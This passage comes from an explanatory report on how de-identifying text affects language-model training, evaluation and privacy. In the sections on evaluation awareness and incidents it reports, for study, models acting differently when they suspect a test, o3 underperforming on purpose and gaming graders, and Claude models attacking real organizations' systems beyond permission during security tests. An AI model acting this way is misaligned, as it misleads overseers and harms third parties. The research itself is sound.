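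The fall was still about 57% in the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's better behaviour, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. According to the same system card, Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does and includes less incriminating information in it. OpenAI considers the simulated version's win rate against the real one, 42.6% for Astra, more informative about awareness. But that win rate measures only what the judge, again GPT-5.6 Sol, could detect, and Astra may notice more.

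### New and rare misbehaviour

Replay can reveal behaviour that the previous model never showed, because the new model writes its own answers. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of GPT-5.1's replayed answers would have discovered calculator hacking before that model's release.

For GPT-5.4, researchers searched about 700,000 live conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least 10 times. The conclusion assumes the search never misses anything that appears 10 times or more. The only evidence for this assumption is the discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

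Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the detection limit in these experiments at about one message in 200,000. A behaviour that rare has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 replays. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour.

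### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their de-identified chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, the WildChat replays were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

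Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, which the grader used to detect deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) included two more models and reported errors of 3.6 and 4.0. The error increased most for answers that hide uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

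On six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as on the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average of only 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, since six of those eight categories are agentic. A few extreme errors may dominate one average but not the other. WildChat's weakness on agentic behaviours is unsurprising, because most of its conversations are short and involve no tools. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

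Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the rate in live use, so old conversations can reveal a new model's faults. Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. For 11 of the models, they could compare their ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the correlation was 0.97. Both methods may be measuring the same ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, so this agreement is weak evidence about rarer and more dangerous behaviour.

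Outside researchers can't use WildChat to run the missing experiment, because its published chats are already de-identified. They could insert surrogates where identifiers were removed and see whether the model's answers change, but only someone with the original conversations can compare those answers with the answers to raw input.

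## Checking whether a model treats the input as a test

Sanitizing an input could change a model's answer even when it removes nothing the model needs. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether someone should examine her swollen wrist today. The right advice is the same whether the message is signed "Ruth" or "[NAME]", but the placeholder may lead the model to infer that no real patient is asking. It might then answer more cautiously or less carefully than it would for a real patient.

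Artificial text may change a model's behaviour by making it suspect a test. To show that this happened, researchers need evidence that the text made the model suspicious, and separate evidence that the suspicion changed its behaviour.

### Asking the model

The most direct way to measure suspicion is to give a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use, as Williams and colleagues did with replayed and live conversations. This works with any model, but the question is itself a sign of a test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. A high score shows that a model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it would have suspected one without being asked.

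In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether they were in an evaluation or talking to a real user. Even when the standing instructions stated that the model was deployed, it answered "evaluation" with a probability between 15% and 55%. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised this probability by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary text.

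The inputs gave good reason to suspect a test, because GPT-5 had written all the text and the researchers had paired it at random with programming questions. Models might treat real messages as tests less often. GPT-5.2 classified only about 5% of live ChatGPT conversations as tests.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A second method searches the model's chain of thought for statements such as "this looks like a test". It doesn't require questioning the model, so it can detect unprompted suspicion. It misses suspicion that the model doesn't write down or that the search doesn't recognize. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a search for key phrases in agents' visible text. Most matches were false positives, such as references to a supervisor program in the task. The share of real cases that the search missed is unknown, and some of the reasoning was encrypted.

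A model's wording can also change during training. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI reported that its o3 model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or monitoring it. Researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, the share of runs with metagaming later fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

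Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) examines how often Beam, Reflection's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), says it suspects it is being tested. A language model searched Beam's reasoning and answers for such statements, both on safety tests and on WildChat prompts, which stand in for deployment. Beam mentioned being tested about as often on most of the safety tests as on WildChat, except on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. Beam sometimes wrote that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which Reflection believes may help it resist.

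This comparison is more informative than the test rate alone. A 3% flag rate on a safety test means little if the judge also flags 3% of answers to real users. But because WildChat is de-identified, the comparison can't show whether raw messages would cause less suspicion.

### Probing internal activations

The third method examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference between the average activations gives a direction, v, and a new prompt's score measures how far its activations point that way:

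v = average activation (real user) − average activation (evaluator)

score(x) = activation(x) · v / |v|

If an activation had only two numbers, and these averaged (3, 1) for real users and (1, 1) for evaluators, v would be (2, 0). A new prompt's score would be the first number in its activation, and a higher score would mean the prompt was more like one from a real user. A tool that computes such a score is called a linear probe.

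Nguyen and colleagues had earlier built probes for Llama-3.3-70B. Their preferred probe separated descriptions of testing and deployment with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. When they applied it to four collections of prompts for testing deception, it classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. But it also gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. A probe may therefore respond to a prompt's format even when the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested.

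Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, the best layer separated WildChat prompts from honesty benchmark prompts with an AUC above 0.7. This result may be somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best of many layers and the two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style.

In every model, at least 93.9% of answers to the honesty benchmark showed no suspicion of a test, according to a GPT-5.4 judge. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was never stronger than 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction did about as well. With so few positive judgements, a strong correlation would have been hard to find. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side in four of the models, the judge's score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore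 influence what a model writes about tests, but it poorly predicts which prompts will make the model write about them.

Developers can probe their own models, but outsiders usually can't, because a company that keeps its model's parameters private rarely shares its activations.

### From suspicion to different behaviour

Researchers can test whether a sign of testing changes a model's behaviour by adding one to an otherwise identical input. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. For each request, they varied only a short note placed before it. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the refusal rate, compared with no note.

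| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal AI safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a machine-style tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews the logged answers | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs answers to improve its product | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The last two notes both mention logging, but the one about a safety team raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points more (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7). So the models responded to more than the logging, even though the safety-team note never used the word "test".

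This is good evidence that a safety test can make a model look safer than it is, but weaker evidence about placeholders, which only hint at a test. The notes may also have worked partly as instructions, because mentioning a safety review suggests what the reviewers want. Refusals could then rise even if the notes didn't change whether the model took the request to be real.

Another approach is to suppress the suspicion inside the model. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified neurons whose activity changed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. They held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level for other text. The share of answers that stated a suspicion of being tested fell from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. One of the models, QwQ-32B,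 also refused less often.

About half of the fall in refusals arose because the same neurons contribute directly to refusal. QwQ-32B's written statements about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall, and the model also refused less often in cases where its reasoning had never mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues therefore caution that earlier experiments of this kind may have changed refusal directly, and not only through suspicion.

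Nguyen and colleagues' results also show how hard such experiments are to interpret. They told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, then tried to restore it by altering activations. Alterations based on their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Altering a feature that another method had linked to Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, close to the 25% recovered by the best alteration, so an alteration can restore accuracy for reasons unrelated to suspicion. Adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%.

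Evidence from other studies is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. Metagaming rose from 23.5% of runs at the end of one stage of training to 54.5% at the model's release, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A developer can't assume that a model will behave better whenever it suspects a test, because its behaviour may depend on what it thinks the test rewards.

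### An experiment on placeholders and stock names

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether placeholders, stock names or example addresses make a model suspicious. Some researchers assume that they do. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a realism scale that gives a test scenario only 2 or 3 points out of 10 if it contains obvious giveaways, such as a telephone number made of fives, a chief executive called John Smith or a fake email address. This is a reasonable precaution, but the scale doesn't measure how models respond to such details.

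Comparing existing inputs that contain a cue with others that don't could be misleading. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examined guard models, which judge whether an AI agent is behaving safely. The decisions of one guard model, GPT-5.6 Luna, differed by 10.5 points between existing inputs with and without a certain marker. When the researchers edited the marker in otherwise identical inputs, the difference was 0.0 points, with an interval of about −3 to 3. The edits did affect another guard model, Haiku, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

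A direct test could use matched versions of the same message:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw | I'm Ruth Parkinson. My wrist is swollen after a fall. My daughter Ellen can drive me. Should I go in today? |
| Placebo edit | I'm Ruth Parkinson. My wrist is puffy after a fall. My daughter Ellen can take me. Should I go in today? |
| Varied surrogates | I'm Joan Whitfield. My wrist is swollen after a fall. My daughter Carys can drive me. Should I go in today? |
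| Stock surrogates | I'm Jane Doe. My wrist is swollen after a fall. My daughter Mary can drive me. Should I go in today? |
| Placeholders | I'm [NAME 1]. My wrist is swollen after a fall. My daughter [NAME 2] can drive me. Should I go in today? |

The placebo edit changes ordinary words and leaves the identifiers alone, so it shows how much the answer varies after any small edit. Other messages could include addresses and telephone numbers. The researchers would choose only messages that a model can answer without the identifiers, because otherwise a different answer might only mean that the model lacked information.

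They would then take these steps:

1. Give the model each version several times, in separate conversations, and record its answers and reasoning.
2. If they have access to the activations, apply a probe to the same conversations.
3. In new conversations, ask whether the message comes from a test. Asking in the original conversations could change the answers.
4. Add a version that openly announces a test, to check that the measurements can detect suspicion at all.
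5. Compare the versions of each message in pairs, and count changes in each direction.

If placeholders turned a helpful answer into a refusal in 3% of pairs and did the reverse in 1%, McNemar's test would need about 780 independent messages to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If placeholders changed the answers, the model's suspicion that it was being tested would be only one possible reason. The researchers could repeat the placeholder version with a standing instruction explaining that the live service hides names to protect privacy, which would give the model an innocent explanation for the brackets. If the answers then returned to normal, suspicion would be the more likely cause. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because Baek and colleagues found that models may not fully believe such instructions.

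Volunteers could donate raw messages for the experiment, which would let outside researchers run it without access to a company's private conversations.

### Real systems taken for simulations

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as artificial. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. A September assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

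Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. The September assessment revised this explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. In its reasoning, it treated only about 1% of the results it received as clear signs of a real system. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems. Some of this gap is reasonable, because only the original model had instructions describing a simulation. But when Anthropic replayed the run from just before a harmful step, with stronger evidence that the system was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, yet went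 ahead with the step about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from following its original plan.

A model can recognize that a situation is real and still act unsafely. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it interacted with the company's system 69% of the time. Adding more evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%.

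The third case is the most relevant to sanitizing. An internal research model stopped its attack after it noticed a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one or made other identifying details look fake. This was one decision in one run, and stopping was rare even with the real name. Still, replays with a fictitious name would not have shown the model's occasional good behaviour, because the real name was its reason to stop.

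De-identified live input could raise a similar problem. If a hospital replaces patients' names with placeholders before the text reaches a model, the model might treat a real patient as part of a test. None of these studies checked whether this happens.

Anthropic later built simulated versions of such situations. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better with real systems, in which case these rates overstate the danger. But they might also mistake a real system for a simulation, as the earlier models did.

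### Why a model might act this way

The incidents may have happened because training taught the models to expect simulations. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use simulated websites and software, so a model is often right to conclude during training that it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that conclusion to justify reckless or dishonest actions. But this behaviour became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it.

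A second possibility is momentum. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's own recent actions seem to have outweighed the earlier reminder.

The model may also have had doubts that it did not state. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when promised that they would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic examined the model's activations and found only weak evidence of hidden doubt. The model's stated belief was persuasive to one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore make a monitor less reliable.

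Baek and colleagues offer a different explanation for misbehaviour in tests, although they did not study these incidents. They suggest that a model that behaves well only under observation may be trying to please AI researchers by producing the behaviour it thinks they find interesting, which they call performative misalignment. Many researchers interpret the same pattern as scheming, which means hiding its goals to avoid correction.

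They mainly argue that a scheming model should behave well whenever it suspects a test. Models remain suspicious even when told they are deployed, so scheming alone would not explain why they misbehave in that setting. They acknowledge that this argument assumes a scheming model always acts on its suspicion. A model that thinks a test is only moderately likely might still risk misbehaving.

They also examined activations in GPT-OSS-20B as it processed recorded examples of models behaving differently under observation. Features related to ratings were more active when the conversation might be used for training than when it was private (0.07 compared with 0.04), while features related to getting caught hardly changed (0.15 compared with 0.14). But the standard errors for the ratings features were 0.03 and 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Artificially activating either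 kind of feature increased sensitivity to signs of a test by about the same amount.

Finally, Baek and colleagues trained four models to be more sycophantic, or eager to agree with the user. All four became better at detecting signs of a test, three of them significantly, but misbehaviour hardly increased. They count this as support for their view, but it could also count against it, because models that misbehave to please researchers should misbehave more as they become more eager to please. Baek and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out scheming, and their experiments can't yet distinguish the two explanations.

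## Choosing training and test conditions

Anyone choosing data for a model, or judging someone else's choice, can begin by asking what text the deployed model will receive and whether the behaviour that matters depends on anything the sanitizer changes.

Developers should first check what the model receives in the live system, because a written specification may be out of date. They can follow a few messages from a patient's phone to the model and note what each program adds, removes or delays. The model might receive old messages quoted below the new one, or a medication list that the training data never included.

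For the second question, it helps to list what the sanitizer alters and which behaviours use it.

| What the sanitizer alters | Behaviour that may depend on it |
|---|---|
| Names | Finding names, addressing the right person, treating patients equally whatever their names suggest |
| Dates | Working out how long a symptom has lasted |
| Ages | Judging risk, checking a dose |
| Clinics and wards | Working out who treated the patient, and for what |
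| Diseases that look like surnames | Recognizing a diagnosis |
| The general look of the text | Anything the model does differently when it suspects a test |

The answers lead to different choices:

1. If the live input is raw and the behaviour depends on an altered detail, train on raw data in a secure setting, or on sanitized data with varied surrogates.
2. If the live input is raw and the behaviour seems not to depend on the altered details, sanitized training data will usually do. Compare the model's answers on raw and sanitized versions of the same records to check.
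3. If a sanitizer will run on the live input, train and test on that sanitizer's actual output, including its mistakes.
4. If the live input is raw but nobody can arrange a raw test, claim only that the model works on sanitized input.

A developer who can't answer the second question should assume that the behaviour depends on the altered details. If the developer has both versions of the records, a four-way test can measure how much it depends on them.

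### Training on raw data

Training on raw data removes the mismatch, but the model may memorize details about patients and reveal them later. Early attempts to extract such details mostly failed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) put invented names into the MIMIC-III notes where the real ones had been, trained BERT on the result, and tried to recover the diagnoses of 27,906 patients from their names.

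In one attack, researchers gave the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___" and checked which diagnoses it assigned the highest probability. Its ranking had an AUC of 0.614, while ranking diagnoses by how common they were, without using the name, had an AUC of 0.926. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes made almost no difference. When the researchers tried to detect whether a name had appeared in training, they did little better than guessing.

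Those results don't make it safe to publish a model trained on raw notes. BERT is poorly suited to generating text, and only 0.3% of the sentences contained a patient's last name. Lehman and colleagues expected larger generative models to leak more and advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

Newer work supports that caution. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 raw inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%. But when the researchers prompted the model with text from its training records, its 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in the matching patients' notes.

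Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, some of which the model could have guessed or copied from the prompt. Another 901 were names, but the published example is a doctor's signature, so the total doesn't show how many patients the model exposed. Stopping training early would not have solved the problem, because in a similar model, memorization had grown substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

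A model can also memorize names that it never has to write. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from German discharge summaries. Names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name.

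The smallest Llama model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 after. Both totals covered only 15 different names, so fine-tuning mainly made the model repeat names more often. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 83 correct completions to 48. Some correct completions are lucky guesses, so a hospital that attacks its own model in this way should also run the same attack on the original model.

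Szep and colleagues also tried to reduce the leakage. Differential privacy, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds random noise, lowered the number of times a model produced any name from the discharge summaries by more than 60%, but it made training unstable. Teaching the finished model to prefer masked text gave more consistent results. Neither method eliminated the risk.

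### Leakage after de-identification

Training on de-identified data still carries a privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's note tries to work out whether it was used to train a model. The attacker de-identifies the note, gives it to the model and looks for the unusually high confidence that models often show on their training data. If the model concerns a stigmatized illness, learning that the note was used may be enough to harm the patient.

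Sarkar and colleagues tried this attack on their diagnosis-code model, which they had trained on de-identified notes, and it had an AUC of 0.79. The share of training notes it correctly flagged was 47 percentage points higher than the share of other notes it wrongly flagged. Training on half as many notes, each cut short, reduced that gap to 36 points but also lowered the model's micro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.64.

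How much an attacker learns from a flagged note depends on how likely the note already was to be in the training data. Suppose the attack flags 70% of training notes and 23% of other notes. If half the notes the attacker checks were in the training data, about 75% of the flags are correct, but if only 1% were, about 3% of the flags are correct.

Removing names does little against this attack because the attack uses the whole text, but its success varies between models. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) found "limited but measurable" leakage from a model that answers questions about patient records.

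Models can also repeat de-identified notes word for word. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on MIMIC-III. It reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 15.3% of tests, compared with 0.1% for a smaller general-purpose Llama 2 model. If the de-identifier worked, these passages contain no patient names, but a relative might still recognize a patient from a rare illness and an unusual family history.

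De-identification reduces the harm from a leak, but it doesn't make a model safe to publish. A model trained on raw notes needs at least as much protection as the notes, so training on raw notes best suits a model that will stay inside the hospital.

### Sanitizing the live input

A hospital can instead sanitize live messages with the same tool it used on the training data. The model then receives the kind of text it was trained on, and an outside company that runs the model receives fewer identifiers. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Redacting Personal Data* that prompts may also be stored in application logs and debugging records, so sanitizing them first protects those copies too.

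One study compared four sanitizers on 100 synthetic résumés. The one that used only fixed text patterns caught 88.9% of the identifiers but missed every referee's name, because unfamiliar names have no fixed pattern. The other three added a language-processing model and caught every identifier. The slowest took about 38 milliseconds, while the language model that received the text took about nine seconds, so speed is not a good reason to skip this step.

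The perfect scores are weak evidence about patients' messages. Every résumé followed the same layout, and the referees had only five different names among them. The researchers also listed ordinary words that the program had mistaken for names, such as the "jack" in "pallet jack", and set it to leave them unchanged. A hospital would need its own list, and would probably keep finding words to add.

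Their idea of searching each message for the account holder's name, which the service already knows, would suit a hospital well. The search would find "Ruth" and "Parkinson" in Mrs Parkinson's messages, but not "Ruthie" unless someone had recorded the nickname. The sanitizers also number their placeholders to keep people distinct, but they treat "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" as different values, so they label one man as both [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2].

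Sanitizing the input of a model trained on raw text may reduce its performance only slightly. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, trained models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The best model had an F1 of 0.86 on original documents and between 0.84 and 0.86 on redacted ones, although the documents averaged 86 identifiers each.

Their medical example is less reassuring. The sanitizer changed "a 54-year-old female" to "a [DATE] female". A model that only classifies the purpose of a doctor's question may not need the age, but a model that decides whether chest pain is urgent needs it.

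Even a very good sanitizer leaves some messages partly raw. Suppose it catches 99% of identifiers and its errors are independent. The chance that it misses at least one of the ten identifiers in a note is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

Of 10,000 such notes, about 960 would still contain a real identifier, and about 40 of those would contain two or more. If errors cluster, as they do when a program repeatedly misses the same nickname, fewer notes would contain missed identifiers, but each of those notes would contain more of them.

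The model must therefore handle placeholders and real names in the same note, where it might take "Ruthie" and [PERSON_1] for two people. The test should use the live sanitizer's output on raw notes, because notes carefully cleaned by hand would contain too few mistakes. The developer can add notes with one identifier put back, and others with a clinical term removed. The service also needs a rule for when the sanitizer crashes, such as sending the message straight to a nurse.

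### Varying the sanitized training data

If the live input will be raw and the developer can't train on raw data, the remaining option is to make the sanitized training data resemble that input. Placeholders don't work for training a model to find names. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, trained a small model to find identifiers and tested it on unaltered documents. Its F1 score was 0.960 when the training documents were also unaltered, 0.656 when their identifiers were replaced with random surrogates, and zero when they were replaced with placeholders. All the documents came from templates, so the gaps could differ on real text.

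They also found that surrogates from a small language model read more naturally than random ones but, in a smaller experiment, produced a worse name-finder, with an F1 of 0.346 compared with 0.506. The language model drew on a narrow set of examples, and an earlier version replaced Chinese, Japanese and German names with the same "Alice Johnson". Variety mattered more than naturalness here, which fits the Belgian result that a model trained on deliberately varied synthetic notes transferred better to a general practice than one trained on a single hospital's notes.

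Placeholders usually hurt performance much less on clinical tasks such as finding diagnoses. Surrogates are still the safer default if the model will receive raw input in live use, because they keep the text looking ordinary and let it train on names in context.

Surrogates also make missed identifiers harder to spot, but they don't reduce the number missed. In Sadani and Kumar's experiment, about 25% of the original identifiers remained in the text whichever replacement they used.

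How well surrogates hide a real name depends on how often they change. Suppose a note mentions Ruth six times and the de-identifier misses the third mention.

| Method | First names in the note |
|---|---|
| Placeholders | [NAME], [NAME], Ruth, [NAME], [NAME], [NAME] |
| One surrogate throughout | Joan, Joan, Ruth, Joan, Joan, Joan |
| A new surrogate each time | Joan, Carys, Ruth, Helen, Ingrid, Mary |
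| The last surrogate kept half the time | Joan, Joan, Ruth, Helen, Helen, Helen |

When the same surrogate is used throughout, "Ruth" stands out as the only different name. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method in the last row. At each mention, the program either keeps the previous surrogate or draws a new one, with equal probability. Because "Helen" appears three times, a real name could appear up to three times without standing out.

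A simulation used 3,617 notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which contained an average of 389 names, telephone numbers and other highly identifying details each. If the de-identifier missed 0.1% of these details, 27.1% of the notes exposed a real identifier when each person kept one surrogate, compared with 0.1% under the alternating method.

The simulation probably overstates the benefit, because it scattered the misses at random. A de-identifier that doesn't recognize "Ruthie" may leave it in every time, which could make the real name the most common one in the note. An attacker can also do more than count names. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier work in which people failed to spot about 70% of the identifiers left among surrogates, while a machine-learning attack could expose about two thirds of them.

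Changing a patient's name partway through a note could also confuse a model about who is who. In one test, a fine-tuned model decided whether a condition belonged to the patient or someone else. It scored about the same with alternating surrogates (F1 0.927) as with the existing text (0.914). But an assistant following several family members through a long conversation might do worse. Alternating surrogates make more sense for notes that will leave the hospital, while using one surrogate per person makes more sense for training inside the hospital, where a missed name does less harm.

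### Testing on raw input without exporting it

A model that will receive raw input needs a final test on raw input, whatever data the developer chooses for training. The developer can send the model to the hospital so that the messages never have to leave. In Britain, researchers already analyse sensitive records in secure data environments. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) discusses environments that follow the "Five Safes", a set of rules covering the project, the people, the setting, the data and the results that leave.

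A test of this kind could work as follows:

1. The developer debugs the test program on synthetic messages, then freezes the model.
2. The hospital installs both on a computer with no internet connection.
3. The program gives the model each raw message and its sanitized copy in separate conversations.
4. Clinicians inside the hospital grade the answers without knowing which version the model received.
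5. The hospital releases only the totals, after combining any that are very small. A single failure at a rare-disease clinic could identify the patient.

The developer may not see the failures, but staff can describe the problem or invent a message that causes the same mistake. After a fix, the next test needs new messages.

The number of messages depends on how rare a failure has to be. If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence:

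*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a test finds no failures in 3,000 cases, the statistical rule of three puts the true failure rate at no more than about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single failure raises that limit to about 0.16%.

The 3,000 cases have to be ones in which the failure could happen. If the failure is telling someone with an urgent problem to wait, and 3% of messages are urgent, then 3,000 random messages include only about 90 urgent ones. Even if the model makes no mistakes on those 90, its failure rate on urgent messages could still be about 3.3%.

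The rule also assumes that the graders notice every failure and that the cases are independent. If the graders notice only half the failures, the limit doubles. If a set of résumés contains 100 referees' names but only five different ones, finding all 100 is much weaker evidence than finding 100 different names.

### When the live data differ for other reasons

Raw records from an archive can still differ from the records a live model receives. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues studied a University of Michigan model that predicts which hospital patients will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection. For the live period, they had both the data the model received each day and the data that later reached the hospital's research database.

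| Data | Period | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research database | 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research database | 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed | 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, so lower is better. AUC fell by 0.011 between the first and last rows. The middle row shows that the passage of time raised AUC by 0.005, while the switch from the research database to the live feed lowered it by 0.016. Almost all of the change in the Brier score came from the passage of time.

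The fall in AUC was small and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056). The study's more useful finding is that 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed at least once between the live feed and the research database. These inputs were coded facts, such as medications and laboratory results, so masked names can't explain the differences.

One cause was that the live feed collected information within about eight hours, while the research database received it a day to a week after staff had entered it, by which time they had sometimes added or corrected details. When the researchers replaced the live medication history with the research version, AUC for the first half of the period rose from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and most of the patients whose two risk scores differed greatly had been in hospital during those failures.

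The Michigan team hid the model's output from the staff treating the patients, an arrangement called a silent trial. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends such trials because they expose a model to natural changes in the data without affecting anyone's care. According to *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), silent trials can reveal incompatible data and technical failures, but can't directly show that a system saves staff time.

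The drop was larger in a newer silent trial. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, used language models to find six side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. The system's F1 for current side effects fell from 0.92 on 263 older notes to 0.72 in the three-month trial, which used 884 new notes. Its F1 for past side effects in the trial was 0.79.

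The two tests did not score exactly the same thing, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the patients, note templates and writing styles had changed. They did not measure the effect of each change separately, whereas the Michigan team separated the effect of time from that of the live feed. Someone who had trained such a system on sanitized notes could easily have blamed the whole drop on sanitizing.

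### A patient-message assistant from inventory to release

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 patient messages a day, about 30 of them urgent. It wants an assistant that moves urgent messages to the front of the queue and drafts replies for nurses to approve. A developer has trained one on 40,000 old messages sanitized with placeholders. The assistant will run on the hospital's own computers.

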